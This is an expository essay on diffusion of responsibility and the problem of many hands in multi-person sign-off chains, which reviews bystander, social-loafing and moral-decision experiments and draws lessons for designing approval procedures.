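# Diffusion of responsibility and the problem of many hands in approval chains

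## What a sign-off chain is and how shared approval can weaken it

A sign-off chain is a procedure in which several people or bodies must approve a decision before it takes effect. Hospitals, banks, aircraft makers and government departments use such chains, mostly for decisions that are costly or hard to undo. The argument for them is that a later approver may catch a mistake that an earlier one missed. But people who know that others must also approve may check less carefully or come to feel that the decision belongs to somebody else, so three approvals might protect the public little better than one.

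Suppose, for example, that a software company wants to release a new version of its product, which may contain a defect that could injure people who depend on it. Three people must approve the release, and any of them can stop it by refusing. The engineer built the new version and knows the code. The safety reviewer works in a separate team and examines the test results and the known hazards. The executive runs the product line and usually signs last.

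### Who counts as a signer

The engineer, the reviewer and the executive are signers because the chain requires their approval. Other people are involved without being signers. A lawyer whom the executive consults is an adviser. The support staff are merely informed of the release date so that they can prepare for calls. An auditor who examines the release six months later can criticise it, and perhaps get the next one stopped, but it is too late to stop this one.

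*RAPID Decision Making* (Huggett and Moran, 2007) makes similar distinctions in describing a tool that the consultancy Bain & Company developed for assigning roles in a decision. Someone with an "input" role has a right to be heard but no vote or veto. The recommendation needs the approval of anyone with an "agree" role. The person who "decides" has final authority and is the only one who can commit the organisation. Someone with an "agree" role who objects must work out an alternative with whoever made the recommendation or take the dispute to the decider. If the decider can then overrule the objection, an "agree" is weaker than a signature in the three-person chain, where a refusal is final.

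So the useful test is whether the release can go ahead when a person refuses to sign. If it can, that person is an adviser, even if there is a line for their signature. Huggett and Moran also mention powerful people who hide that they make a decision by attributing it to a committee they lead, which makes the other members look like signers when they are not.

A right to refuse also does little if its holder will not use it. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Handbook* (2009), a manual on preventing human error, describes the crash of Air Florida Flight 90 in Washington in 1982. Ice had interfered with the instruments that showed engine thrust. The co-pilot pointed out the odd readings to the captain at least five times during the takeoff but did not oppose his decision to continue, and 74 of the 79 people on board died. An engineer several grades below the executive could easily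 do the same, raising a concern without using her formal veto.

### Approving in sequence and in parallel

The company can collect its approvals in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, the engineer signs first, then the reviewer, then the executive. The engineer has a reason to check less carefully because she knows two more people will look at the file. The executive has one too, because the two earlier signatures look like evidence that the release is safe. In parallel, all three receive the file on the same day and answer separately. Nobody can rely on an earlier signature, but everyone still knows that two colleagues are reading the same file.

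Order and visibility are separate choices, however. The company could run the approvals in sequence but hide the earlier verdicts from later signers. Or it could send everyone the file at once, with a shared form that shows signatures as they arrive, which would put the last signer in much the same position as the executive at the end of a sequence.

The protection also depends on what each signer examines. If all three examine the whole release, a defect has to get past three people. If the engineer looks only at the code, the reviewer only at the list of hazards and the executive only at the business case, a coding error has to get past just one person, and the three signatures make the release look better checked than it is.

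### What "less responsibility" can mean

People who complain that a chain dilutes responsibility may mean that a signer puts less effort into checking than she would if the decision were hers alone, that she feels less answerable for the result, or that she deserves less blame if the release hurts someone. These often go together and are easily confused, but each can happen without the other two.

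Suppose the executive feels fully responsible for the release but reads only the reviewer's two-page summary, not the test results behind it, because the reviewer has a superb record. The executive has checked less without feeling any less responsible, and is no less to blame if signing off was supposed to include reading the test results. The Department of Energy handbook calls this kind of trust the "halo effect," in which people stop checking a colleague's work because of that colleague's experience or education.

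Now suppose the engineer runs every test she would have run alone, sees a worrying result, and signs anyway because she regards the release as the executive's call. She did all the checking but no longer felt that the result was hers to act on. She deserves as much blame as if she had been the only signer, since she knew about the problem. The handbook includes a real case of that attitude, from the 1984 disaster at the Bhopal pesticide plant in India. An operator testified to noticing that a closed valve lacked the metal disc meant to keep water out of a chemical tank, and added, "It was not my job to do anything about it."

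A reviewer can also deserve less blame without being less careful or feeling less responsible. Suppose the engineer falsifies a test log to hide a defect. The reviewer checks the log line by line, as carefully as he would check anything, and feels fully answerable for his approval. If the defect then causes an accident, he may feel dreadful, but he deserves less blame than if he had run the tests himself and carelessly missed the defect, because a colleague deceived him.

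The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Printing the executive's name at the top of the form might make the executive feel more answerable, but it will not teach someone who cannot read test results to do so. A rule that assigns blame after an accident may do little to improve earlier checks if the signers never think about the rule while they work.

### The basic terms

*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a task when it is shared than when it is done alone, and experiments have found it. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) named it in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* and distinguished it from the output a group loses through poor coordination. They had in mind tasks like pulling on a rope, where the group's output is the sum of everyone's exertion. Checking a release depends more on accuracy than on exertion, so showing that signers loaf too requires separate evidence.

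The *bystander effect* is that a person is less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. It concerns what people do, so it is closest to effort, although for a signer the equivalent of helping is raising the alarm or refusing to sign. Darley and Latané (1968) hypothesized in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* that the more bystanders there are, the less likely any one of them is to step in, or the more slowly they will do so.

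*Diffusion of responsibility* is the weakening of each person's sense of responsibility when others share the task or decision. According to *Diffusion of Responsibility*, a teaching page from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, people feel less pressure to act because they believe someone else will, and less guilt when they do nothing. Darley and Latané offered diffusion as one of three explanations for why bystanders hold back. The other two were that each member of a group can expect little or no punishment for a failure they all share, and that a bystander who cannot see what the others are doing can assume somebody is already dealing with the emergency.

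Expected punishment is easy to confuse with deserved blame. If the company gives all three signers a mild reprimand, each of them may still have deserved dismissal. The Department of Energy handbook uses "diffusion of responsibility" differently, mainly to mean a group's willingness to take a risk that none of its members would have taken alone.

The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of determining which individuals deserve blame for an outcome to which many contributed. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that people contribute to an organisation's decisions in so many different ways that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart use a stricter definition, quoted in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.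 They limit the problem to cases where the group can reasonably be held morally responsible but no individual can. If all three signers in a chain were careless, an investigator would face a hard case under Thompson's description, but the case would not meet the stricter definition because individual signers could reasonably be held responsible.

Philosophers dispute who is to blame in such cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, Michael Zimmerman and others deny that responsibility is a fixed amount that is split into smaller shares as the group grows.

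### Why every signer could have stopped the release

A person is *pivotal* if a different choice by her would have changed the outcome. Whether signers are pivotal depends on the approval rule. Suppose the company needed only two approvals out of three, and all three people signed. Nobody was pivotal, because any two signatures would have been enough, and each signer could truthfully say that her own made no difference. If only two had signed, both would have been pivotal.

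The chain in the example requires all three signatures, so any one signer could have stopped the release by refusing, even if the other two still signed. Every signer is therefore pivotal in every release that such a chain approves, and "my signature made no difference" is false for all of them. The same is true of longer chains, where the tenth of ten required signers can stop a release just as surely as a sole signer could.

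This fits the usual test of causation, which Thompson also starts from. Under that test, a person's act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. He cautions that passing the test makes someone one cause among several, and does not show that she was the most important cause or that she is responsible for all the harm.

A signer might offer a related excuse: "If I had refused, they would have found someone else to sign." This may be true, since the company could replace a reviewer who refuses. Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause. He replies that if it excuses the reviewer, it also excuses each possible replacement in turn, until no one is responsible. He therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. The excuse still matters to someone designing an approval chain because,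 if it is true, a reviewer's refusal would not stop the release.

"I thought the others had checked" is a different plea. It concerns what the signer knew, so her being pivotal does not refute it. The executive can concede that refusing would have stopped the release and still maintain that nothing suggested she should refuse. On Thompson's account, ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive has no excuse if she avoided asking questions so that she could deny knowledge later, or if she should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, even if she could not have foreseen the particular one. His example is strong pressure to finish a job fast, which makes people more likely to compromise on safety. The plea is therefore weak if the executive set a punishing deadline and then assumed that the reviewer had been thorough. It is much stronger if the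 reviewer sent her a signed list of tests that he had never run and she had no reason to doubt it.

The same thought can weaken the checks before anything goes wrong. The engineer's careful check changes the result only if the release contains a defect that she would catch and that the reviewer and the executive would both miss. If she thinks highly of them, her own effort seems nearly worthless to her, and each of them can reason the same way about the other two. All three may then sign a release that nobody has examined closely, although any one of them could have stopped it. The Department of Energy handbook gives a two-person example, in which a supervisor assumes that a technician is competent and so does not look closely at the work. The chance of an error is then the same as if the technician had worked alone.

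### The questions a designer meets

Someone who has to set up a chain like this meets the practical questions in roughly the following order.

1. Will the signers check less carefully because others are signing too, and under what conditions?
2. Will sharing the decision make it easier to approve a release that they know or suspect to be harmful, as the engineer did with her worrying test result?
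3. How many more defects would another signature catch, and at what price? Huggett and Moran note that each additional person whose agreement a decision needs generally adds time and effort.
4. Who should check what, in what order, and who should see whose verdict? Good intentions do not settle this. At Aspire Public Schools, a Californian charter-school operator that Huggett and Moran describe, two senior managers both felt responsible for the high schools and both worked extremely hard, yet their jobs overlapped in some areas and left gaps in others.
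5. Should a rule name one person in advance to answer for the decision, and what powers would that person need?
6. If a harmful release gets through anyway, how much blame does each signer deserve?

The signers can also be institutions. Company officers, a board, outside reviewers and governments may all have a part in releasing an advanced AI model. The designer of the approval chain first has to find out which of them can actually refuse.

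## Recognising when signers will do less checking

The amount of social loafing depends heavily on how the work is set up. It disappears in some experiments, and in a few others people work harder with a partner than alone. Most of the evidence comes from staged emergencies, shouting and simple laboratory tasks, so a designer has to judge how much of it applies to a signer reading a file.

### The seizure experiment

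Darley and Latané designed their 1968 experiment after newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping. Each student sat alone in a small room and believed that he or she was discussing college life with other students over an intercom, but the other voices were recordings. One supposed student mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, his speech broke down, he begged for help and said he was going to die, and after about two minutes he went silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the real student could not find out what anyone else was doing, and the experimenter had said that he would not be listening.

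Some students believed that only they could hear the seizure, some that one other person was listening, and some that four others were. Before the voice stopped, 85% of the first group had left the room to report the emergency, compared with 62% of the second and 31% of the third. The average response times were 52, 93 and 166 seconds. Every student in the first group eventually reported the seizure, but more than a third of the third group never did. The groups were small, with 13 students in the first and third and 26 in the second, and the difference in speed between the first two could have been due to chance.

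Extra bystanders barely changed the victim's chance of getting help by the time the voice stopped, even though he needed only one of them to act. Darley and Latané gave a formula for the chance that at least one of *n* bystanders helps, 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*, where *P* is each one's chance of helping. With the percentages above, it gives 85% for one bystander, 86% for two and 84% for five. Early on, extra bystanders made things worse. After 45 seconds, the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a lone bystander and none from a group of five. A sign-off chain has a similar structure, because one refusal is enough to stop an approval.

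Afterwards, the students who had known about other listeners said that this had not affected what they did, although the results show that it had. A company that asks its signers whether they rely on one another could likewise get honest but mistaken answers. Even the students who failed to help were concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding what to do when the experiment ended.

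### Shouting, and some tasks closer to reading

A bystander either helps or does not, so the seizure experiment cannot measure how hard people try once they have started. In an old experiment by Max Ringelmann, groups of eight pulled a rope with only 49% of the force expected from eight people pulling separately. Latané and colleagues followed this up by measuring effort through noise. In their first experiment, groups of six male students clapped and cheered as loudly as they could. Pairs produced 71% of the sound pressure expected from their solo performances, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%.

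Part of that shortfall came from poor coordination rather than reduced effort. Sound waves from several people partly cancel out, and people shout in different directions and at slightly different moments. For the second experiment, Latané and colleagues gave the students blindfolds and headphones and played a loud recording of shouting, so that they could not hear themselves or anyone else. On some trials they told a student that one or five others were shouting with him when he was shouting alone. Poor coordination could not affect the sound on those trials, but the students still shouted at only 82% of their solo intensity with one imagined partner and 74% with five.

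Real pairs in the same experiment managed 66% and real groups of six 36%. Reduced effort therefore explains 18 of the 34 percentage points lost in pairs and 26 of the 64 lost in sixes. Latané and colleagues attribute about half of the overall loss to reduced effort. The first imagined partner lowered effort by 18 points, and the next four together lowered it by only another 8. If checking works the same way, adding a second signer reduces each person's effort more than adding any later one.

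One explanation favoured in "Many Hands Make Light the Work", a study of students shouting in groups, is incentives. When nobody can tell how loudly each person shouted, any reward for the noise is in effect split between *n* people, so each gets back only 1/*n* of what their extra effort earns. The paper also discusses whether people were aiming for enough noise instead of the most noise, but considers this unlikely in its own experiments because the students had to repeat aloud that they would shout as loudly as they could. This second explanation fits signers much better, since they usually want a file to be good enough and may expect a colleague to do part of the work.

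In a 1977 experiment by Petty and others, which Latané and colleagues cite, people did a task closer to desk work, evaluating poems and editorials. They reported less mental effort when they were in a group of unidentifiable evaluators than when they alone were responsible. This is suggestive, but the effort was self-reported.

Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, recruited online workers to sort 1,567 Twitter messages about a typhoon in the Philippines. The workers had an hour to pick out reports of damage, map them, and verify and correct each other's entries. They worked alone or in teams of up to 32, and their pay depended on their own time and the team's performance. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, partly because they drifted towards easier and less productive tasks. A signer could do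 the same by correcting the wording of a safety report without reading the test results.

Even so, the largest teams got more done than the same number of people working separately, because they gained more from collaborating than they lost in effort. This finding is based on only four teams. In a sign-off chain, signers who each review a file separately may put in less effort without gaining much from collaboration, since they have little chance to divide the work or correct one another.

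### Why people work hard in some groups

*Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993) pooled 78 studies that compared people working together with people working alone. On average, people in groups tried less hard by 0.44 of a standard deviation, which means that about two-thirds of the people working alone tried harder than the typical person in a group. The size of the effect varied a great deal between studies, and the paper proposed the Collective Effort Model to explain why.

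According to the model, people work hard when they expect their effort to lead to an outcome they value. That depends on a chain of beliefs, and the model multiplies them together, so that a very low value for any one of them can remove the motivation even if all the others are high. For the engineer, the reviewer and the executive in the earlier example, the beliefs are these:

1. Trying harder will improve my own check. An executive who cannot interpret test results has no reason to believe this, and will gain little from another hour with them.
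2. A better check by me will make the whole chain more likely to catch a defect. The engineer may doubt this if she thinks the reviewer would catch the same defect anyway.
3. If the chain catches a defect, something will change. A reviewer who has seen the company replace a colleague for refusing to sign may expect the release to go ahead regardless.
4. What happens to the release will make a difference to me. It might affect the signer's reputation, pay or conscience.
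5. I care about that difference. A signer may care about customers' safety and also about an early release date, and the second can pull against careful checking.

Other signers weaken the second belief most directly. Suppose a thorough review would raise the engineer's chance of catching a certain defect by 30 percentage points. If she were the only signer, the chain's chance of catching it would also rise by 30 points. If she believes that one of her colleagues is 80% likely to catch it anyway, her thoroughness seems to add only 6 points, because it matters only in the remaining 20% of cases. Her estimate determines how hard she works, even though it may be quite wrong.

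The model also explains why removing one cause of loafing may not be enough. A bonus for finding defects strengthens the fourth belief, but it does not help an executive who cannot read the evidence.

### What shrinks or reverses the effect

Karau and Williams found less loafing, or none, when others could evaluate each person's contribution. Latané and colleagues had expected this, because people can't free-ride when they are scored individually and rewarded according to their scores. A signature identifies who approved the release, but not whether that person spent two days on the file or two minutes. Signers' efforts can be distinguished only if the company also records which tests each signer examined and what they found.

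Loafing also shrank when people found the task meaningful. *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives* (Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco, 2002) describes an older experiment by Pepitone in which people who thought their tasks were important felt more responsible and produced more. A reviewer who approves 200 releases a year and has never found a serious fault may stop regarding any single review as important, even if an accident would be grave.

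A distinct contribution also helps, because nobody else can then make up for its absence. *An empirical link between motivation gain and NBA statistics*, an article on effort in basketball teams, describes the *Köhler effect* as extra effort by weaker members when they work with stronger ones. The effect is most consistent in tasks where the weakest member determines the group's result, and it depends partly on the weaker member feeling indispensable.

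Whether signers will do less checking depends on who checks what. If they all examine the whole release, the best check determines whether they catch a defect, so a weaker signer can easily rely on a stronger one. If each signer is the only person to examine a certain part, the release is only as safe as the weakest check. Dividing the work this way should encourage each signer to check carefully, but it also means that no part gets a second check.

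Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that feeling indispensable matters. *Effort Gains in Occupational Teams* examined particular events at work and found that people put more extra effort into their team's work when they felt indispensable to the team. Competition with teammates had no clear effect, but the evidence that indispensability matters more is weak, because a statistical model that treated the two as equally important fitted the data about as well.

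People may work harder in a group than alone if they expect a partner to do badly, which psychologists call *social compensation*. In experiments by Williams and Karau (1991), a partner secretly working for the researchers said that he did not intend to try hard, or that he was bad at the task. Participants then did more than when they worked individually, provided that the task seemed meaningful. This goes against another suggestion by Latané and colleagues, that people who suspect their partners of slacking will slack too, to keep things fair. Both may be right, because people will probably cover for a weak partner when they care about the result and match his low effort when they do not.

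Distrust can therefore be useful in sign-off chains. An engineer who thinks the reviewer is careless may check more than she would alone, and one who admires him may check less. People in a chain of highly respected colleagues may therefore each check less than their records suggest. Appointing a careless reviewer to prompt more checking would still be a mistake, because the engineer's extra work would have to make up for everything he misses.

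### When bystanders do step in

Later research has confirmed the basic bystander effect but found large exceptions to it. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. Overall, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when the emergency seemed dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, when the other bystanders were not strangers, and when they were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing. Experiments that used such actors therefore probably exaggerate how much the presence of others normally reduces helping.

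An earlier experiment by Fischer and others, described by the British Psychological Society, shows how much danger can reduce the effect of other people's presence on helping. Participants became aware of a man turning violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

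Fischer and colleagues think that people recognise a dangerous emergency as real more quickly and clearly, which makes them more agitated and more likely to help. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites their review as evidence that the bystander effect does not hold in dangerous emergencies. The review's own summary is more cautious, reporting a weaker effect in dangerous situations generally and no reduction in certain ones. However, according to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review that covers research using footage of real incidents, Lindegaard and others found no relation between how dangerous an incident was and whether bystanders intervened.

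Even if the bystander effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies, that offers signers little reassurance. A defect in a release may be capable of killing people, but the reviewer sees it as a slightly odd number in a table. If people act in dangerous emergencies because the danger is obvious, the bystander effect is likely to be strongest where a problem is ambiguous and easy to miss, as most problems in documents are.

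*Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known challenge to the popular story about bystanders. They studied security camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. The odds that someone would intervene rose by about 10% with each additional bystander. They also point out that later research has questioned the newspaper account of the Genovese murder.

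These results are compatible with the seizure experiment, because the chance that somebody helps can rise as a crowd grows even if each person becomes less likely to help. On average, about 16 bystanders watched each conflict and fewer than four stepped in. The recordings do not show what those people would have done if they had been alone. The researchers also counted calming gestures and touches as intervention, and treated everyone except the two main parties as a bystander, which would include their friends. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene* adds that the cameras covered nightlife areas where some bystanders had probably been drinking, and that the design cannot establish what caused the interventions.

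A designer should still distinguish between how carefully each signer checks and how many defects the whole chain catches, since an extra signer may improve the total even if each one checks less. But people on a street can see that a fight is continuing and nobody has stepped in, and then decide to act. A signer who has skimmed a file has no similar sign that the others skimmed it too.

### Whether signers feel less responsible

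Forsyth and colleagues tested how people's sense of responsibility changes with group size. They put 122 students into groups of two, four, six or eight and had them take a supposed test of group intelligence and solve a murder mystery. They then told each group, at random, that it had done very well or badly. Each student divided 100 points of responsibility for the result among all the group's members, and separately rated everyone's contribution from 1 to 5.

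| Group size | Average share of responsibility students gave themselves | Equal share | Average rating of own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.8% | 50% | 4.42 |
| 4 | 27.6% | 25% | 4.03 |
| 6 | 17.8% | 16.7% | 4.23 |
| 8 | 13.0% | 12.5% | 3.56 |

The experiment by Forsyth and colleagues shows that people in larger groups claim a smaller share of responsibility, but it does not establish how much less responsible they feel. A student dividing 100 points among eight people will normally keep fewer than one dividing them between two, even if both feel fully answerable for the result. The contribution ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, and they fell clearly only in groups of eight. The points are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the paper's conclusion that responsibility diffuses in proportion to group size.

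It is more informative about how people distribute responsibility within a group. Students who saw someone else as the leader took 19.6% of the responsibility, compared with 31.8% for the rest. Some of that gap arises because members of pairs, who gave themselves about half the responsibility anyway, rarely called their partner a leader. After a failure, students who saw themselves as leaders accepted 42% of the responsibility, compared with 24% for those who did not. No one in a group of eight claimed to be the leader. In the three-person chain, the engineer and the reviewer may similarly see the executive as the leader, whether or not the executive agrees.

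Expertise could have a similar effect, but the evidence conflicts. Forsyth and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Schwartz and Clausen, which found that bystanders were less likely to get involved if they thought someone with special training was also present. In the seizure experiment, students responded just as fast when the other listener claimed to have worked in an emergency ward, but only five students heard that version.

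Feeling less responsible does not always lead people to do less. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a Spanish study, asked roughly 1,550 people to imagine witnessing violence by a partner, either alone or with others. Those who imagined other witnesses rated a bystander's responsibility a little lower (5.14 against 5.45), but their stated willingness to help the victim hardly changed (6.31 against 6.42, a difference that could be chance). They also judged the same violence slightly less severe. Imagined responses are a poor guide to behaviour, but signers might similarly take a worrying test result less seriously because colleagues have seen it too.

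### Signs to look for in a real chain

Signers resemble the bystanders in the seizure experiment in that they know others are involved, usually cannot tell how carefully the others are working, and can stop the harm without help. The differences are just as important. A bystander hears the emergency, but a signer has to look for the defect. Bystanders are also mostly strangers who meet a problem once and have no assigned duty, while signers are assigned to check, handle many files and get to know their colleagues. Familiarity made bystanders more helpful in Fischer and colleagues' review, but it can also make signers trust each other too much.

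Shouting is a poorer comparison, since extra exertion always produces more noise and may not produce a better review. Latané and colleagues' percentages therefore cannot tell a designer how many defects a second signer will miss. Experiments on inspection and double-checking are a better guide to that. The older work is more useful for identifying the circumstances in which signers have little reason to try. A designer should expect less checking in a chain with several of these features:

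- The record shows who signed but gives no indication of what each person examined.
- All the signers look at the same material, and each has a high opinion of the others.
- Someone has to sign without the skill, time or access needed to find a defect.
- Earlier refusals or warnings changed nothing.
- Nearly every file is routine, and signers hardly ever learn of a defect that they missed or caught.
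- The signers regard one of their number as the real decision-maker.
- Silence counts as approval after a deadline. A signer who hesitates then has the same effect as a bystander who hesitates, whereas in a chain that requires actual signatures the hesitation would hold up the release.

People are poor judges of how others affect them, so a designer should look at what signers do as well as asking them. If the same people approve some files alone and some jointly, the company can compare how long they spend on each kind, which evidence they open and how many problems they report. The files should be similarly difficult, since companies tend to send the hardest decisions to the most signers.

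## Recognising when sharing a decision makes a harmful one easier to approve

A signer can also check a file properly, find the problem and approve it anyway, as the engineer did with her worrying test result. Economists have studied this failure in experiments where participants know exactly what harm their choice may do, so careless checking cannot explain the results. These experiments differ in whether one person can prevent the harm by refusing, as any signer can in a chain where everyone must approve. Some of the best-known findings come from experiments where a single refusal could not prevent it.

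### When a refusal does not stop the harm

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each if they agreed to the killing of a healthy young mouse. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. A laboratory would otherwise have killed all the mice as surplus, but participants learned this only afterwards. Of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money.

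Another 128 people decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who agreed to the killing received €10, and one agreement was enough to kill all eight mice. 58.6% agreed, including at least one person in every group, so all the mice were killed. The difference between the two rates is only modestly significant (*p* = 0.04), but a second experiment found a larger difference. People either kept €10 or gave it up so that a children's cancer charity would receive €15. When deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight, where one person keeping it cancelled the whole group's donation.

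Falk and colleagues explain the difference with a short calculation. Let the €10 be worth 1 to a participant, and let *c* be how bad the death of the eight mice is for her, in the same units. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the other seven all refuse, the only case in which her choice decides whether the mice die. If she takes the money, she ends up with 1 − *c*. If she refuses, the mice still die with probability 1 − *p*, so she can expect −(1 − *p*)*c*. Taking the money is at least as good whenever *c* is no larger than 1/*p*. Someone deciding alone has a *p* of 1, so she agrees only if the mice matter to her no more than €10 does. Someone who puts *p* at 10% agrees even if the mice matter ten times as much.

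Participants' beliefs fit this account, since people took the money more often when they thought it less likely that everyone else would refuse. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) report that 17 people guessed that nobody else in their group had agreed to the killing, and only one of them agreed to it. A minority seem to have followed a rule regardless of consequences, since about 18% of those certain they could not save the mice still refused.

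Participants might have invented pessimistic beliefs about their chance of being pivotal to excuse a choice they had already made. To check this, Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved observers to estimate that chance in the charity experiment. The observers' estimates were about the same as the participants'. *Pivotal or Popular*, by Gee, Kiyawat and colleagues, provides better evidence that the beliefs matter, because the experiment fixed people's chance of being pivotal by design. People whose donation was needed to trigger a matching gift were more than twice as likely to donate.

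The finding applies where the company can replace a reviewer who refuses, or can pick whichever of several officials is most willing to sign. A signer whose refusal is final cannot use the excuse that someone else would have approved the decision anyway. Falk and colleagues give bribery as an example, since someone seeking an illegitimate permit needs only one corrupt official. They also quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped conceal Enron's losses, as saying that if he had objected, "they would have just found another CFO," though he added that this did not excuse him.

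### When one refusal is enough

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) included a condition much closer to a sign-off chain. A participant deciding alone chose between $5 each for herself and a stranger, and $6 for herself with $1 for the stranger. In the shared version, two people made this choice for both of them at the same time. The unfair split went ahead only if both chose it, so either could protect the stranger. According to *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), 26% of participants chose the unfair split when deciding alone and 65% did when sharing the decision.

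If the two choices in each pair are independent, a 65% rate of unfair choices produces the unfair outcome in about 42% of pairs (0.65 × 0.65). That is higher than the 26% for people acting alone, even though either member of a pair could veto the outcome.

The calculation by Falk and colleagues cannot explain this. Suppose one participant thinks there is a chance *q* that her partner will choose the unfair split. If she chooses it too, there is a chance *q* that she gains a dollar and the stranger loses four, and otherwise her choice changes nothing. A lower *q* reduces the expected gain and harm in the same proportion, so someone who cared only about consequences would choose as she would alone. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) argues more bluntly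 that people reveal their true preferences once nobody can single them out for condemnation.

A signer may gain from approving a release even if somebody else then stops it, because the executive's goodwill might go to everyone who signs. In that case, a signer who expects a colleague to refuse can earn the goodwill without doing much wrong. The engineer with the worrying test result may be counting on the reviewer to refuse.

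Later evidence gives weak support for an effect as large as the one Dana and colleagues found, a jump from 26% to 65%. Kirchkamp and Strobel used a game with the same structure and had people decide alone, with another person or with a computer. Their 2018 working paper reports that sharing the decision had no effect on how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on what they chose. But the highlights of the journal version, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019), say that selfish choices increased when people shared the decision with a computer, and that people behaved much the same with a human partner. Larson and Capra (2009) did confirm another of Dana and colleagues' findings, that people behave less fairly when they can avoid finding out how their choice affects someone else.

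### Hoping that somebody else will refuse

A signer who refuses usually loses something, such as her boss's good opinion. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, studied this situation with 378 participants in Hamburg. People, alone or in groups of two or three, could each pay €3 of their own €10, and a stranger received €5 if at least one of them paid. Over all the rounds, they paid 56% of the time when alone, 43% in pairs and 36% in threes. The stranger still tended to do better when more people could pay. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* also reports that, with more bystanders, each person was less likely to give but recipients were better off.

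Campos-Mercade found that adding a second person makes help less likely when nearly everyone is conscientious. He first identified the people who paid to help a stranger when they alone could help, then told participants how many such people were in their pool of six. In pairs, 52% of conscientious participants paid when the pool was mostly conscientious, compared with 69% when it was mostly selfish. Those in the mostly conscientious pool were relying on each other's good character. When only one person in the pool was conscientious, the stranger was 19 percentage points more likely to get the money from a pair than from one person. When all six were conscientious, the stranger was 18 points less likely to get it from a pair. A pair and a single person were equally likely to help when about five in six were conscientious.

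His model shows how this could happen among signers. In one example, everyone in a chain would refuse a harmful release if she were the only signer, but refusing has a personal downside equal to 30% of the value she places on preventing the harm. The signers decide simultaneously and cannot talk to each other. In the model, the chance that at least one refuses falls from 100% with one signer to 91% with two, 84% with three and 74% with ten. So adding people of good character can make it less likely that anyone objects. This happens because of the personal downside, without which every conscientious signer in the model would refuse.

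Campos-Mercade also reanalysed 80 experiments from Fischer and colleagues' review of the bystander effect and found a similar crossover, at around 80%. He warns that chance variation alone would produce some of this pattern in those studies, so his laboratory result is the better evidence.

### What people do when they can see earlier choices

Falk and colleagues also ran the charity experiment with people deciding in sequence. Each person learned her position, from one to eight, and what everyone before her had chosen. Everyone in the groups, and some of those deciding alone, then faced the same choice again.

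| How people decided | Kept the €10, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | almost unchanged |
| Simultaneously in groups of eight | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In sequence, all positions | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| In sequence, first position only | 43.3% | 76.7% |

The overall figure for sequences is high because one selfish choice destroyed the donation, whatever later people chose. In the first round, 94.8% of those who chose after that kept their money, compared with 32.2% of those who chose while the donation was still intact. The 32.2% is lower than the rate among people deciding alone.

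When everyone else in a chain has signed off on something harmful, the last signer has a reason to refuse and a reason to approve. She knows that her refusal would stop the release and that nobody after her can refuse instead, but she also learns from the signatures that her colleagues think approving is acceptable. Falk and Szech point out that participants who saw an unbroken run of generous choices learned that their own choice might still be decisive and that the people around them were behaving well. Both encouraged generosity, so the experiment cannot show which influence is stronger when they conflict.

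In the first round, people in the first position were about as generous as people deciding alone. Most of those who gave up their €10 then learned that somebody later in the line had destroyed the donation anyway, and in the second round over three-quarters of first movers kept the money. A reviewer whose refusals keep getting overruled is likewise learning that refusing makes no difference. If refusals in a chain do hold, experience should teach signers that refusing works, but only if somebody occasionally refuses.

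### Whom people blame

Signers may approve something harmful because they expect someone else to be blamed. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) tested whether delegating a decision shifts the blame for it. In their experiment, one participant could choose a fair or an unfair division of money, or hand the choice to a second participant. Those who lost out could then pay to punish either of them. When the second participant chose the unfair division, that person received most of the punishment, rather than the one who had delegated. Avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating.

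This result does not depend on whether one refusal stops the harm, but it does depend on someone really giving up the decision. An executive who signs "on the reviewer's recommendation" has kept her veto. The experiment did not test whether outsiders would treat her as having delegated.

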